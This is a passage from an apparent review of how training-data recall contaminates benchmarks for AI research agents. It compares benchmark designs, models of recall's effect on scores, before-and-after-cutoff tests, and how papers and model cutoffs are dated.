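Runs that used the same family of methods as the source paper matched its score 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for other runs. The benchmark's builders take this as a sign that methods close to a problem's scientific structure work better, but a model that had partly memorized the paper would produce the same pattern.

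The other result suggests that remembering the paper helps little. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the paper and told to reproduce its method, it came within 5 per cent of the published score, or beat it, on 30 tasks. Without the paper, it met the stricter standard of matching or beating the score on 33. The comparison is not quite fair, because reproducing a demanding method within four hours may be harder than choosing a convenient one. Even so, if having the paper did not help this model, vaguely remembering it probably did not either.

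### Only a question

Agents can benefit most from recalling a paper when the builders withhold both its method and its result and then grade a written conclusion. HeurekaBench does this, as do three other benchmarks, which try to limit that benefit in different ways.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses papers about the behaviour of language models. Its core set is 30 papers from 2024 and 2025 at the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. All the experiments use public data and models and can run within a day on modest hardware.

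A language model first breaks each paper down into a tree, with the overall research question at the root, narrower questions branching from it, and individual experiments at the tips. The builders choose an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and give the agent the question one level above it. They also tell it which datasets to use and how to measure the outcome, but the agent has to design the experiment. If they specified the whole experiment, the task would be replication.

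In one task, taken from the paper *Lost in the Middle*, the question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The reference answer is that accuracy follows a U-shape, highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

To score an agent, a language model splits its conclusion and the published one into individual claims and compares them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports. Recall (R), used here in a different sense than earlier, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score, F1, is 100 × 2PR / (P + R). The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 in runs made mostly in August 2025. Results varied widely between attempts at the same task.

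A model tends to remember a result like a U-shaped curve from reading about a paper, and here the title reveals half the answer. The best score on the task was 91.7. Wang and colleagues attribute such high scores to experiments that are easy to carry out, which is plausible, but the scores could also reflect recall. Wang and colleagues also chose papers from leading conferences as a proxy for impact, which favoured work that models are more likely to know.

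In another task, by contrast, the agents seem to have reported what their own flawed experiments showed, since repeating the published conclusion would have scored higher. The task came from a study of racial bias in medical predictions, which removed every indication of race from clinical notes, then put back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained hints of the patient's race. Two of the four agents scored zero and none scored above 34.2.

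Wang and colleagues also compared papers from before and after two models' training cutoffs and found no strong sign of contamination. They left web access open because they could not block it for commercial agents, but they read through the runs and saw no agent look up the source paper.

BAISBench uses older papers. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* describes its discovery test, which has 193 multiple-choice questions from 41 single-cell studies published between 2019 and 2024, only ten of them in 2024. The agent receives the dataset and a short account of the research background, written as though the work were the user's own, and then answers a set of questions, usually five. A correct answer earns one point. Where a question has several correct options, choosing some of them and no wrong ones earns half a point.

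One set of questions is about the lungs of two newborn babies. Some of them require the data, such as which major cell type was most abundant, but others hardly do. One question is what evidence supports the existence of two distinct populations of matrix fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. The options include a difference in mitochondrial genes, a complete absence of connective-tissue markers in one population, and distinct gene expression profiles. A biologist would choose the last without opening the file, because distinct expression profiles are the usual evidence for two populations.

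GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the builders report no test of how many can be answered without the data, which makes the main result hard to interpret. The best agent, STELLA, performed about as well as five graduate-level bioinformaticians, who each answered a fifth of the questions. The language model mattered more than the design of the agent around it. Replacing the model in Biomni with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 brought that agent close to the human level. Stronger models analyse data better, but they also know more biology and more papers, and either advantage would raise the score.

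In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into making prior knowledge unhelpful. Their 21 tasks come from five studies published between 2021 and 2026, with nine from the two oldest. They turn a paper's claim into a task only if they can reproduce it from the data the agent will receive, much as in HeurekaBench. One of the five studies, a 2021 atlas of lungs from people who died of COVID-19, is also a source paper for BAISBench, a lightly checked and much less strict quiz.

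The agent must answer in a fixed vocabulary, for example by naming a cell state and the direction of a change, and a program checks the answer for an exact match. The builders choose wrong options that an agent would reach by taking a shortcut, such as naming the genes that textbooks associate with a cell type.

In the melanoma tasks, agents had to work out which T cells were reacting to a tumour. They had to consider both whether a T cell was physically attached to tumour or other target-presenting cells and whether many cells shared its receptor, a sign that the cell had multiplied. Many models instead chose unattached cells with high levels of CD39 or PD-1. These are familiar markers of T cells that have been fighting a tumour, but the data did not support that answer.

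One task tests whether agents rely on prior knowledge instead of the data. The benchmark's builders swapped two labels in the dataset, one for cells captured singly and one for cells captured in a cluster with tumour cells, and left the gene activity and receptor data unchanged. An agent that examined the data would notice that the two groups' behaviour was reversed. Many models reinterpreted the result to fit the expected biology, and others followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised. Knowing the published finding doesn't help, because the paper doesn't contain the correct answer for the altered dataset. The same method could be used with any source paper, however old, but it tests whether an agent notices an anomaly, not whether it can make the original discovery.

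The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4 per cent. It passed all three attempts on only two of the 21 tasks. Failing runs were often partly right, and LLM judges gave them an average of 58.7 per cent for intermediate steps. The agents tended to find the relevant cells and then draw the wrong conclusion. Low scores on papers that have been public for up to five years suggest that recalling the papers helps little in this format, but the paper does not report a control in which agents work without the data, which would settle the question.

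*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) describes a companion benchmark that applies the same approach to spatial biology, which records where in a tissue each measurement was taken. The benchmark has 24 tasks, and three combinations of model and software tied for first place, each passing 8 of 72 runs (11.1 per cent). Two used GPT-5.5 and one used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Raw data and an open-ended report

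*ResearchClawBench* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete research report. Each of its 40 tasks, spread over ten fields from astronomy to neuroscience, comes with a description of the goal, raw data and a selection of related papers. Without seeing the source paper, the agent decides what to analyse, runs the analysis, draws the figures and writes up the result.

Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task from the contents of the source paper. In a task about hypothetical particles called ultralight bosons, the agent has measurements of the mass and spin of two black holes. It earns marks for summarising those measurements properly, working out which particle masses they rule out, and deriving limits on how strongly the particles interact. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scores the report out of 100. A score of 50 means the report is as good as the source paper, and a higher score means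 it goes further.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score of the autonomous agents, 21.5. Most agents scored above 70 on a separate measure of professionalism, but their analyses departed from the source paper in method or evidence. In a quantum computing task, an agent called OpenClaw correctly found that a circuit's reliability falls as it gets deeper, but left out most of the checks and the error model that the marking scheme required. It scored 27.45, the best result of any autonomous agent on that task.

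An agent that remembered only a paper's headline finding would earn just a few marks under such a scheme. Remembering the whole paper would help it far more, because the marks follow the paper's sequence of analyses and the agent would know which checks the judge would look for. An agent that chose a different but sound route could lose marks, although Xu and colleagues intend the scale to leave room for results that improve on the paper.

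An agent can complete some tasks without remembering the paper, because the task materials contain the answer. In the published task list, the objective for measuring the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, includes the source paper's value, 73.50 with an uncertainty of 0.81. Another objective includes the conclusion that a form of dark energy in the early universe could partly resolve a disagreement between two kinds of measurement, and the data file for that task contains the best-fit values from the paper's tables. An agent given these materials can report the right conclusion without discovering anything, which is a more basic failure than contamination in training.

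The software Xu and colleagues use to test models directly also includes web search, scholarly search and a tool for reading web pages. The agent's folder does not contain the source paper, but they describe no restriction on these tools that would prevent an agent from finding it online.

### The designs compared

The table lists the benchmarks by the material the agent receives. The scores are not comparable across rows. They come from models released between early 2025 and mid-2026, and stronger models have come out since.

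| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Publication dates of source papers | Web access | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReplicationBench | Full text with key numbers masked, data, instructions | 2018–2025 | No browsing tool | 22% of tasks, averaged by paper |
| NatureBench | Data, problem and measure of success | 2022–2025 | Search off | Matched the paper on 47.8% of tasks, surpassed it on 17.8% |
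| FIRE-Bench | Question, datasets and evaluation criteria | 2024–2025 | Not blocked; builders inspected the runs | F1 of 46.7 |
| BAISBench (discovery test) | Data, background and multiple-choice questions | 2019–2024 | Not stated | About level with graduate bioinformaticians |
| scBench-Long | Data, experimental context and a question with a fixed answer vocabulary | 2021–2026 | Not stated | 25.4% of runs |
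| ResearchClawBench | Raw data, related papers and a research goal | Not stated | Search tools supplied to models tested directly | 21.5 out of 100, where 50 equals the paper |

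## How far recency reduces recall

Using recent source papers should reduce recall even when the papers appeared before a model's cutoff, because a model is likely to remember last year's paper less well than a classic. Publication and cutoff dates are less reliable than they seem. Even if the dates were exact, the size of the reduction would depend on how models come to remember papers, and benchmark builders need a way to measure it.

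### How a model comes to remember a paper

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly each time a passage comes up, so the model learns a claim more strongly when it recurs in many documents than when it occurs once. According to *LLM-Metrics* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's recall of a fact depends strongly on how often the fact occurs in the training data.

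Later papers often restate a published finding when they cite it, so the finding appears in more documents over time. The main result of a 2015 paper with a thousand citations may appear in thousands of documents, while the result of a paper published two months before the training cutoff may appear only in the paper itself, a preprint and a news item. Recall should therefore decline gradually as publication dates approach the cutoff, and reach zero after it.

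Citation counts give a rough measure of this repetition. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately a model could produce the bibliographic records of real papers. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from inventing plausible records to recalling real ones. Beyond about 1,200, it reproduced records almost word for word, although volume and page numbers stayed unreliable. Few papers collect 90 citations in their first year. However, the test covered only bibliographic records, and a model may remember what a paper showed without remembering who wrote it.

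*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall increases with model size and with how often a topic occurs. A larger model may therefore remember a little-cited paper that a smaller model was trained on but cannot recall. As a result, a benchmark that was hard to answer from memory when its builders tested it can become easier as models grow.

Correlations like these cannot prove that repetition causes recall, because much-cited papers differ from others in many ways besides repetition, but experiments that plant text in the training data can. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalysed results from Hubble, a project that trained two otherwise identical models and inserted benchmark questions into the training data of only one. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about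 40.

Zhang and Stadie also ran an experiment closer to the case of a published finding. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on news-style documents about real events. One copy's documents stated how each event turned out, and the other's left the outcome out. Both copies then estimated the probability of each event. The copy trained on the outcomes had the smaller error, and its advantage grew from about 0.01 on a squared-error scale after one document to 0.063 after 64. The documents reported the outcomes in ordinary prose, so the model could benefit without having seen the questions. A model trained on a source paper could likewise benefit on a new benchmark question written from it, because the paper already contains the answer.

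### What recall adds to a score

A simple model shows how recall affects a benchmark score. Let r be the chance that the model recalls the answer to a question, and assume that it always answers correctly when it does. Otherwise it has to reach the answer some other way, by analysis or an informed guess, and it succeeds with chance s. The expected score is:

score = r + (1 − r)s

With hypothetical values of r = 0.2 and s = 0.4, the model recalls 20 per cent of the answers on papers from before the cutoff and gets 40 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent right, for a score of 20 + 32 = 52 per cent. On papers from after the cutoff, r is zero, so the score is 40 per cent.

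The 12-point drop is smaller than the 20 per cent of answers the model recalled, because the model would have solved some of those questions anyway. The drop is r(1 − s), so it shrinks as the model improves. With the same r and an s of 0.9, the scores before and after the cutoff would be 92 and 90 per cent. A strong agent can therefore recall a fifth of the answers and lose only two points, a drop too small for a benchmark of 50 questions to detect.

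The formula treats recall as all or nothing, but a model may remember a result only vaguely. Zhang and Stadie represent a probability forecast under partial recall as P = (1 − w)H + wY, where H is the forecast the model would make without the leaked information, Y is the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and w is the strength of the memory, from 0 to 1. Suppose the event happened and H is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.16. A memory of strength 0.5 moves the forecast to 0.8 and cuts the squared error to 0.04, removing three quarters of it. In general, the memory removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so even a strength of 0.3 removes about half.

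The planted-text experiment supports the main prediction, that leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. After 64 documents, the benefit was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest, though the formula overestimated it for the hardest group. The exact numbers apply only to forecasts scored by squared error, but weak recall could help a research agent too. For example, a model that recalls only that some paper linked IL6 to ageing muscle could not reproduce the reference answer, but it could use that link to choose which gene to test first.

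### Why a drop at the cutoff can mislead

Under the formula, a drop in a model's score between papers from before and after its cutoff can be put down to recall only if s is the same for both sets of questions. If the later questions are harder and s falls from 0.4 to 0.28, a model with no recall will score 40 and 28 per cent, the same 12-point drop as before. If the later questions are easier and s rises to 0.52, a model that recalls a fifth of the earlier answers will score 52 per cent on both sets, and its recall will go undetected.

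Question difficulty can change over time because researchers take up new methods, journals change what they accept, or a benchmark builder finds more suitable papers of one kind in a given year. A model's training data also covers the terms, tools and background of work done near its cutoff better than those of work done a year later, so the model may score lower on later questions even if it never saw the answers to the earlier ones.

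Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this by testing five leading models on forecasting questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, as in a contamination check. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which someone running that check would take as leakage.

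They also proved that a single model's scores cannot show how much leakage there is, however many questions it answers. Unless we know or assume how the model would have done on the earlier questions without leakage, the same scores are compatible with any amount of leakage, from none to the maximum. So neither a drop in scores on later questions nor a flat profile shows whether a benchmark is free of recall.

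### Comparing models with different cutoffs

A second model with an earlier training cutoff can separate recall from question difficulty. Suppose model A scores 52 per cent on papers from 2024, which could have been in its training data, and 40 per cent on papers from 2025, which could not. Model B's cutoff is the end of 2023, so neither set could have been in its training data. If B scores 35 per cent on both sets, the questions did not get harder, and A's 12-point drop is probably recall. If B drops from 35 to 27 per cent, harder questions account for 8 points of A's drop, which leaves 4 for recall. This difference-in-differences comparison depends on how much B's score changes, not on its overall level.

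The comparison assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful when one is much weaker. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B when they compared it with GPT-5, which they chose because its scores changed over time in a similar way. When they compared it with the far weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they found an apparent gain of 0.055 from leakage. A model that is too weak to benefit from easier questions scores much the same on both sets, so the stronger model's legitimate gain looks like recall. Benchmark builders will often face this problem, since a model with an earlier cutoff is usually older and weaker.

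A sharper version looks for a sudden change at the model's cutoff, because difficulty and background knowledge should change gradually, whereas recall stops at that date. Zhang and Stadie applied it to LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 programming problems dated by the contests that released them. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop for either model at the other dates they tried.

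The same approach, applied to forecasting questions, found no sudden change at the cutoffs of four leading models, though it would have missed small effects. A separate comparison of GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from related models found a sudden change at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. Such tests need many dated questions on both sides of the cutoff, and HeurekaBench has too few near any one date.

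### Before and after the cutoff in research benchmarks

FIRE-Bench, which asks agents to rediscover findings about language models, has one of the more careful before-and-after comparisons. Wang and colleagues first rated each task's difficulty, without using the agents' scores, on three scales: how many stages the experiment needs, how much it depends on controlling for other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. Within each difficulty level, they then compared scores before and after the cutoff for two models running in the OpenHands agent, using cutoffs of June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5.

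| Model | Difficulty | Average F1 before cutoff (tasks) | Average F1 after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

When tasks of similar difficulty are compared, the models did not consistently score higher on earlier papers. Both did better on later papers among the hard tasks, and results at the other levels were mixed. Across all levels, GPT-5 averaged about 44 on the 18 earlier tasks and 30 on the 12 later ones. That drop overstates any contamination, because about half of it comes from the earlier set having more easy tasks (six, compared with one in the later set).

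The other half comes almost entirely from the medium tasks, where GPT-5's score fell by 21 points. The comparison is seven tasks against six, and scores vary widely between tasks, so the drop could be due to chance or recall. Wang and colleagues write that the comparison suggests no strong contamination but does not prove there is none. They add that an agent that has seen the paper still has to write and run code to recover the finding. This is only a partial safeguard, because the score depends only on the agent's conclusion, and an agent whose experiment failed could still write down the conclusion it remembers.

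*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents receive the original data and code, without identifying details, and must reproduce the published results. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.3 per cent on papers from before its cutoff and 96.2 per cent on later ones. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.9 per cent on earlier papers and 62.5 per cent on later ones. The pattern was similar with preprint dates instead of journal publication dates.

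Claude Code solved nearly everything, so recall could hardly have raised its score. By the formula, if it had recalled half of the earlier answers, it would have scored only about two points higher on them than on the later ones. Codex's flat result is more informative, because recalling a fifth of the earlier answers would have produced a gap of 7 or 8 points. If the two sets were equally difficult, Codex recalled very little.

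### Asking models what they remember

Another approach is to look for recall directly. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild published biological AI tools from scratch. The agents had no internet access and received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The three tools were ProteinMPNN (2022), which designs protein sequences; RFdiffusion3 (September 2025), which generates protein structures; and a molecular design tool whose code is private. Each of four models attempted each tool six times, for 24 runs per tool.

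An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the record of each run for details of the original tool that the agent could not have found in its materials. It flagged 17 of the 24 runs on ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, compared with four on RFdiffusion3 and three on the private tool. It rated seven runs, all on ProteinMPNN, as clear evidence of recall, meaning that the agent had correctly reproduced several details that were not obvious.

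The flags on the other two tools are weak evidence of recall. All seven came from runs of a single model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, and the judge rated each as only suggestive. The judge flagged more runs when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36), so it may have mistaken some details the agent had read in the paper for recall. The judge was also a weaker model than the best agents it was evaluating.

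A second check compared the agents' code with the public code and counted only exact matches of at least 25 consecutive tokens, the words and symbols that make up a program. Claude Opus 5 had the largest overlap on ProteinMPNN, an average of 6.3 per cent when it had only the abstract. For RFdiffusion3, no model averaged more than 0.3 per cent. These results agree with the judge's, though this check can miss cases where an agent remembers a design but writes the code differently.

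Besides being newer, RFdiffusion3 is much more complex than ProteinMPNN, and no agent unequivocally reproduced it, so the agents had fewer chances to show that they knew its details. On ProteinMPNN, signs of recall did not track success. The judge flagged five of Qwen's six runs, yet Qwen had the lowest scores. Claude Opus 5 outperformed the published tool on the main measure, which copying alone would not explain. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that there is moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN but that its contribution to the scores is unknown.

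*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models propose research hypotheses. To measure recall, Mo and colleagues asked 21 models to reproduce each source paper's background section and reference list, then scored the overlap with the real text from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.014 for background sections and 0.060 for reference lists, and most models answered that they did not know the paper. Models that reproduced more of the source material scored slightly lower on the benchmark.

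Nearly all the source papers appeared after the models' cutoffs, so this is roughly the result to expect when models recall nothing. Asking the same models about older papers as well would have helped check that the probe detects recall where it should exist. Recitation is also a demanding test, because a model may be unable to repeat a paragraph and still know which gene the paper reported as more active in old muscle.

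Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether the agents recognised the 54 social-science papers by giving them the anonymised code and data and asking for each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got all four right for six papers (11.1 per cent). It found the exact title for 18.5 per cent and the year for 48.1 per cent, and most of its other titles were wrong guesses. Codex got all four right for none and usually answered that it did not know.

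A model that fails to name a paper may still remember its results. The test probably also underestimates how often a co-scientist would recognise a source paper, because benchmark questions usually include the topic, as the one about ageing muscle does.

Removing identifying details can lower agents' scores substantially. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100 per cent on 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench when they could see titles, author names and document identifiers. Without these details, Claude Code dropped to 88.9 per cent of tasks and Codex to 76.5 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the original scores mixed retrieval of known answers with genuine reproduction. However, most of Codex's drop came from runs that failed to produce a result, so removing the details may also have made some packages harder to run.

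Ten tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' own benchmark provide stronger evidence against recall. They lack necessary data or code, so the correct response is to report that the result cannot be reproduced. An agent that remembered the published number could have given it anyway, but neither Claude Code nor Codex did so in any of three runs. When the agents also received the paper, they tended to copy the printed result, and accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 per cent for Claude Code and 90 per cent for Codex. Their use of the published answer when they had it suggests that they did not remember it without the paper. Tasks with deliberately missing data would be easy to add to other benchmarks.

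### Rewritten questions and the missing drop

Language models write the questions in HeurekaBench and many similar benchmarks, which affects what a before-and-after test can detect. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used language models to search 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025 for theorems with a single definite answer, and to turn these theorems into questions. The team discarded questions that took fewer than six steps of reasoning or had an easily guessed answer. Experts checked the rest, leaving 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

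Eight models answered the questions, two from each of four developers, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. No developer's models showed a consistent drop after the cutoff. On the mathematics questions, six of the eight models scored 1.5 to 4.1 points higher on later papers, while o3-mini lost 3.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.2.

Zhang and colleagues first interpreted this as a success. Earlier benchmarks that copied questions from public sources did show drops, so the team argued that generating questions that require multi-step reasoning protects against contamination. Their 2026 revision, *Test of Time*, adds new experiments and draws a more cautious conclusion.

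In the most important new experiment, the team wrote fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers and gave them to the same models. This time, scores usually dropped after the cutoff. Only the question format had changed, so whether the drop appeared depended on the format.

The same effect appeared in two other sets of questions. For 400 LiveCodeBench problems, o4-mini changed the wording and variable names but kept the solution, for example by turning an array of numbers into a list of weights. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones. For multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, o4-mini rewrote the question and left the answer options alone. GPT-3.5-turbo's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a gain of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini still lost 5.0 points, down from 7.6.

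Zhang and colleagues also traced a model's answers back to its training data. They used OLMo 2, an open model, because most developers do not release their training data, and they chose 40 papers that OLMo 2 had definitely been trained on. Each paper had one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first in 17.5 per cent of cases and in the top three in 25 per cent.

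One interpretation is that rewriting prevents verbatim recall. The generated question no longer resembles anything in the training text, so the model has to work out the answer and gains little from having seen the paper. The influence results and the programming problems support this. Rewriting left the problems' solutions unchanged, so the later problems should not have become easier relative to the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie, who discuss this work, also expect rewriting to weaken the effect of memorization.

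The other interpretation is that the model still benefits from having seen the paper, but the before-and-after test cannot detect it. Most models did better on later papers, so something other than recall must have been raising their scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results, which make easier questions. Easier questions could hide a modest drop caused by the loss of recall. Zhang and colleagues say that the lack of a drop does not rule out contamination, and they recommend checking any such result with other methods.

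The evidence favours the first interpretation for questions that need a long derivation, but it does not rule out some hidden benefit from having seen the paper. Influence functions estimate where an answer came from, not how many more questions the model got right because of the paper. Measuring that would require training two models, one with the papers and one without, and giving both the rewritten questions. Zhang and Stadie did something similar for forecasts, and the leaked outcomes raised scores even though the text did not contain the questions.

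Rewriting questions will probably protect co-scientist benchmarks less than it protected the mathematics questions. The reference answer to HeurekaBench's cytokine question closely follows a sentence in the source paper, so a model that has memorized the sentence can answer without reasoning, however the question is worded. The question is therefore more like the Wikipedia items, where the answer stayed the same and one of the three models still lost 5 points after its cutoff.

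## When a paper became public and when a model stopped learning

Benchmark builders compare the date each paper became public with the date a model's training data ended to find papers that cannot have been in that data. Findings often circulate long before a journal publishes them, and a model's knowledge may end months before or after the cutoff its developer reports. An error in either date can add a task to the benchmark whose answer was in the training data.

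### The dates of a paper

A finding usually becomes public in stages. Researchers may present it at a conference, whose organisers publish a short abstract, and then post a preprint, a full manuscript that has not yet passed peer review. They deposit the data in an archive and the code in an online repository. Once a journal accepts the paper, it often puts the article online before assigning it to an issue. A paper's first appearance is the earliest date on which its findings were public in any form.

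Some of these stages reveal more than others. A preprint normally contains the whole argument, with figures and numbers. A conference abstract has room only for the main result, but that may be enough to answer a question about the direction of an effect. A table of gene counts would teach a language model very little, but the summary archived with it may include the conclusion. Code repositories can reveal more, because computational notebooks often keep their output. It is hard to tell when a repository became public, because its history shows when each file changed, but the owner may have kept everything private until the article came out.

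A journal's online date and issue date are usually close together. *Multimodal cell atlas of the ageing human skeletal muscle* appeared online in *Nature* on 22 April 2024, and its issue date is May. A benchmark builder who used the issue date would date the paper a few weeks late.

Databases can also introduce date errors. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 tasks based on biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. Its authors found that when a record lacks a month and day, its date may default to 1 January, so a paper from September 2026 can look like one from the start of the year. This does little harm when a builder is choosing source papers, because it only makes a new paper look too old to use. It is more serious in a search tool that should return only older literature, because the tool could return a paper from after the cutoff.

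### The muscle atlas and its preprint

The source paper for the question about cytokines in ageing muscle was public for almost two years before a journal published it. Kedlian, Wang and colleagues (2022) posted a preprint, *Human skeletal muscle ageing atlas*, on bioRxiv on 25 May 2022. *Nature Aging* published the atlas on 15 April 2024, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute announced it the same day. Citation records list articles from March 2024 in *Biological Reviews* and *Scientific Data* as citing Kedlian and colleagues. These articles came out before the journal version, so they probably cited the preprint.

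The atlas supplied 10 of the 50 multiple-choice questions in sc-HeurekaBench, as well as 11 open-ended ones. Panigrahi and colleagues print three of these multiple-choice questions as examples, and the preprint would help answer all three. One asks which cell types increase in aged human muscle and offers B cells, Schwann cells, T cells and vascular cells. In 2022, Kedlian and colleagues had already reported more B cells and T cells in older donors, but fewer Schwann cells and fewer of several kinds of vascular cell. Another question asks which genes define a newly described group of nuclei near the junction between nerve and muscle. The preprint and the journal article highlight the same three genes, GRIA2, EFNA5 and SORBS2.

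The preprint covers only part of the answer to the cytokine question:

| Reference answer | Preprint, May 2022 | Journal article, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IL6 rises in smooth muscle cells and pericytes | Yes, as a tendency in humans and mice | Yes |
| IL6 rises in tenocytes and fibroblasts, with a trend in arterial endothelial cells | Only a general statement that IL6 rises in several cell types | Yes |
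| IGF1 falls in fibroblasts | Mostly lower in stromal cells, a group that includes fibroblasts | Yes |

A model that remembered the preprint could therefore give the direction of both changes and two of the cell types, but it would need the journal version or the data for the rest.

Recalling a preprint can also lower a model's score, because findings may change before journal publication. Between the 2022 preprint and the 2024 article, the number of donors in the atlas grew from 15 to 17, and some results about muscle fibres changed. In the preprint, Kedlian and colleagues reported that nuclei marked by the gene OTUD1 became more common with age in slow-twitch fibres and did not change in fast-twitch fibres. In the article, they reported the increase in fast-twitch fibres instead. A model that recalled only the preprint would get a question about this wrong.

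It is safer to give every finding in a paper the date the paper first appeared than to date each finding separately. Separate dates would treat the result about IL6 in tenocytes as new in April 2024 and would let a builder keep some questions that would otherwise be dropped. But a model that already knows the direction of the change can more easily guess the details.

### Reported and effective cutoffs

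A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the effective cutoff, the date at which testing shows that the model's knowledge of a given kind of source ends. One model can have several effective cutoffs because its developer may have collected news, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers at different times.

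Cheng and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be low for text that resembles the training data. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

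The knowledge of three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, best matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's knowledge best matched versions from 2019. FalconRW's developers left out Wikipedia's own website, but the model still picked up Wikipedia text from other sites, and its effective cutoff was around January 2020.

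Cheng and colleagues traced these mismatches to two causes. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. Several old versions of an article can therefore outweigh the newest one.

Scientific papers are less exposed to this problem because, like newspaper articles, they seldom change after publication. Cheng and colleagues also tested newspaper articles, using 500 *New York Times* articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when the web pages in the Pile ended, so the effective cutoff matched the reported one. A paper with a preprint falls somewhere between a newspaper article and a Wikipedia page. If the training data contain more copies of the preprint than of the journal article, a model may predict the older version better, as the Wikipedia results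 suggest.

Perplexity tests need access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) quizzed models instead. They had a language model draw about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered before the event. The same language model, in a separate run, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. An algorithm then searched for dates at which a tested model's average score dropped abruptly.

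Some models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The later drop fits its reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may mark the end of the main training data, with a smaller amount of newer text added later. That newer text could include a paper from 2024, so the first drop doesn't justify treating the paper as unseen.

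Developers had reported a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models in the comparison. The last measured drop came before the month of the reported cutoff for 17 of them, in the same month for three, and in a later month for three. A model can do badly on recent events for reasons other than missing data, so the earlier drops don't prove that reported cutoffs are cautious. The model may have learned to refuse questions about dates after its stated cutoff, and small models retain less of their training data. Two versions of Llama 3.1 share a reported cutoff of December 2023, but the last drop came in September 2023 for the version with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and in March 2023 for the version with 8 billion.

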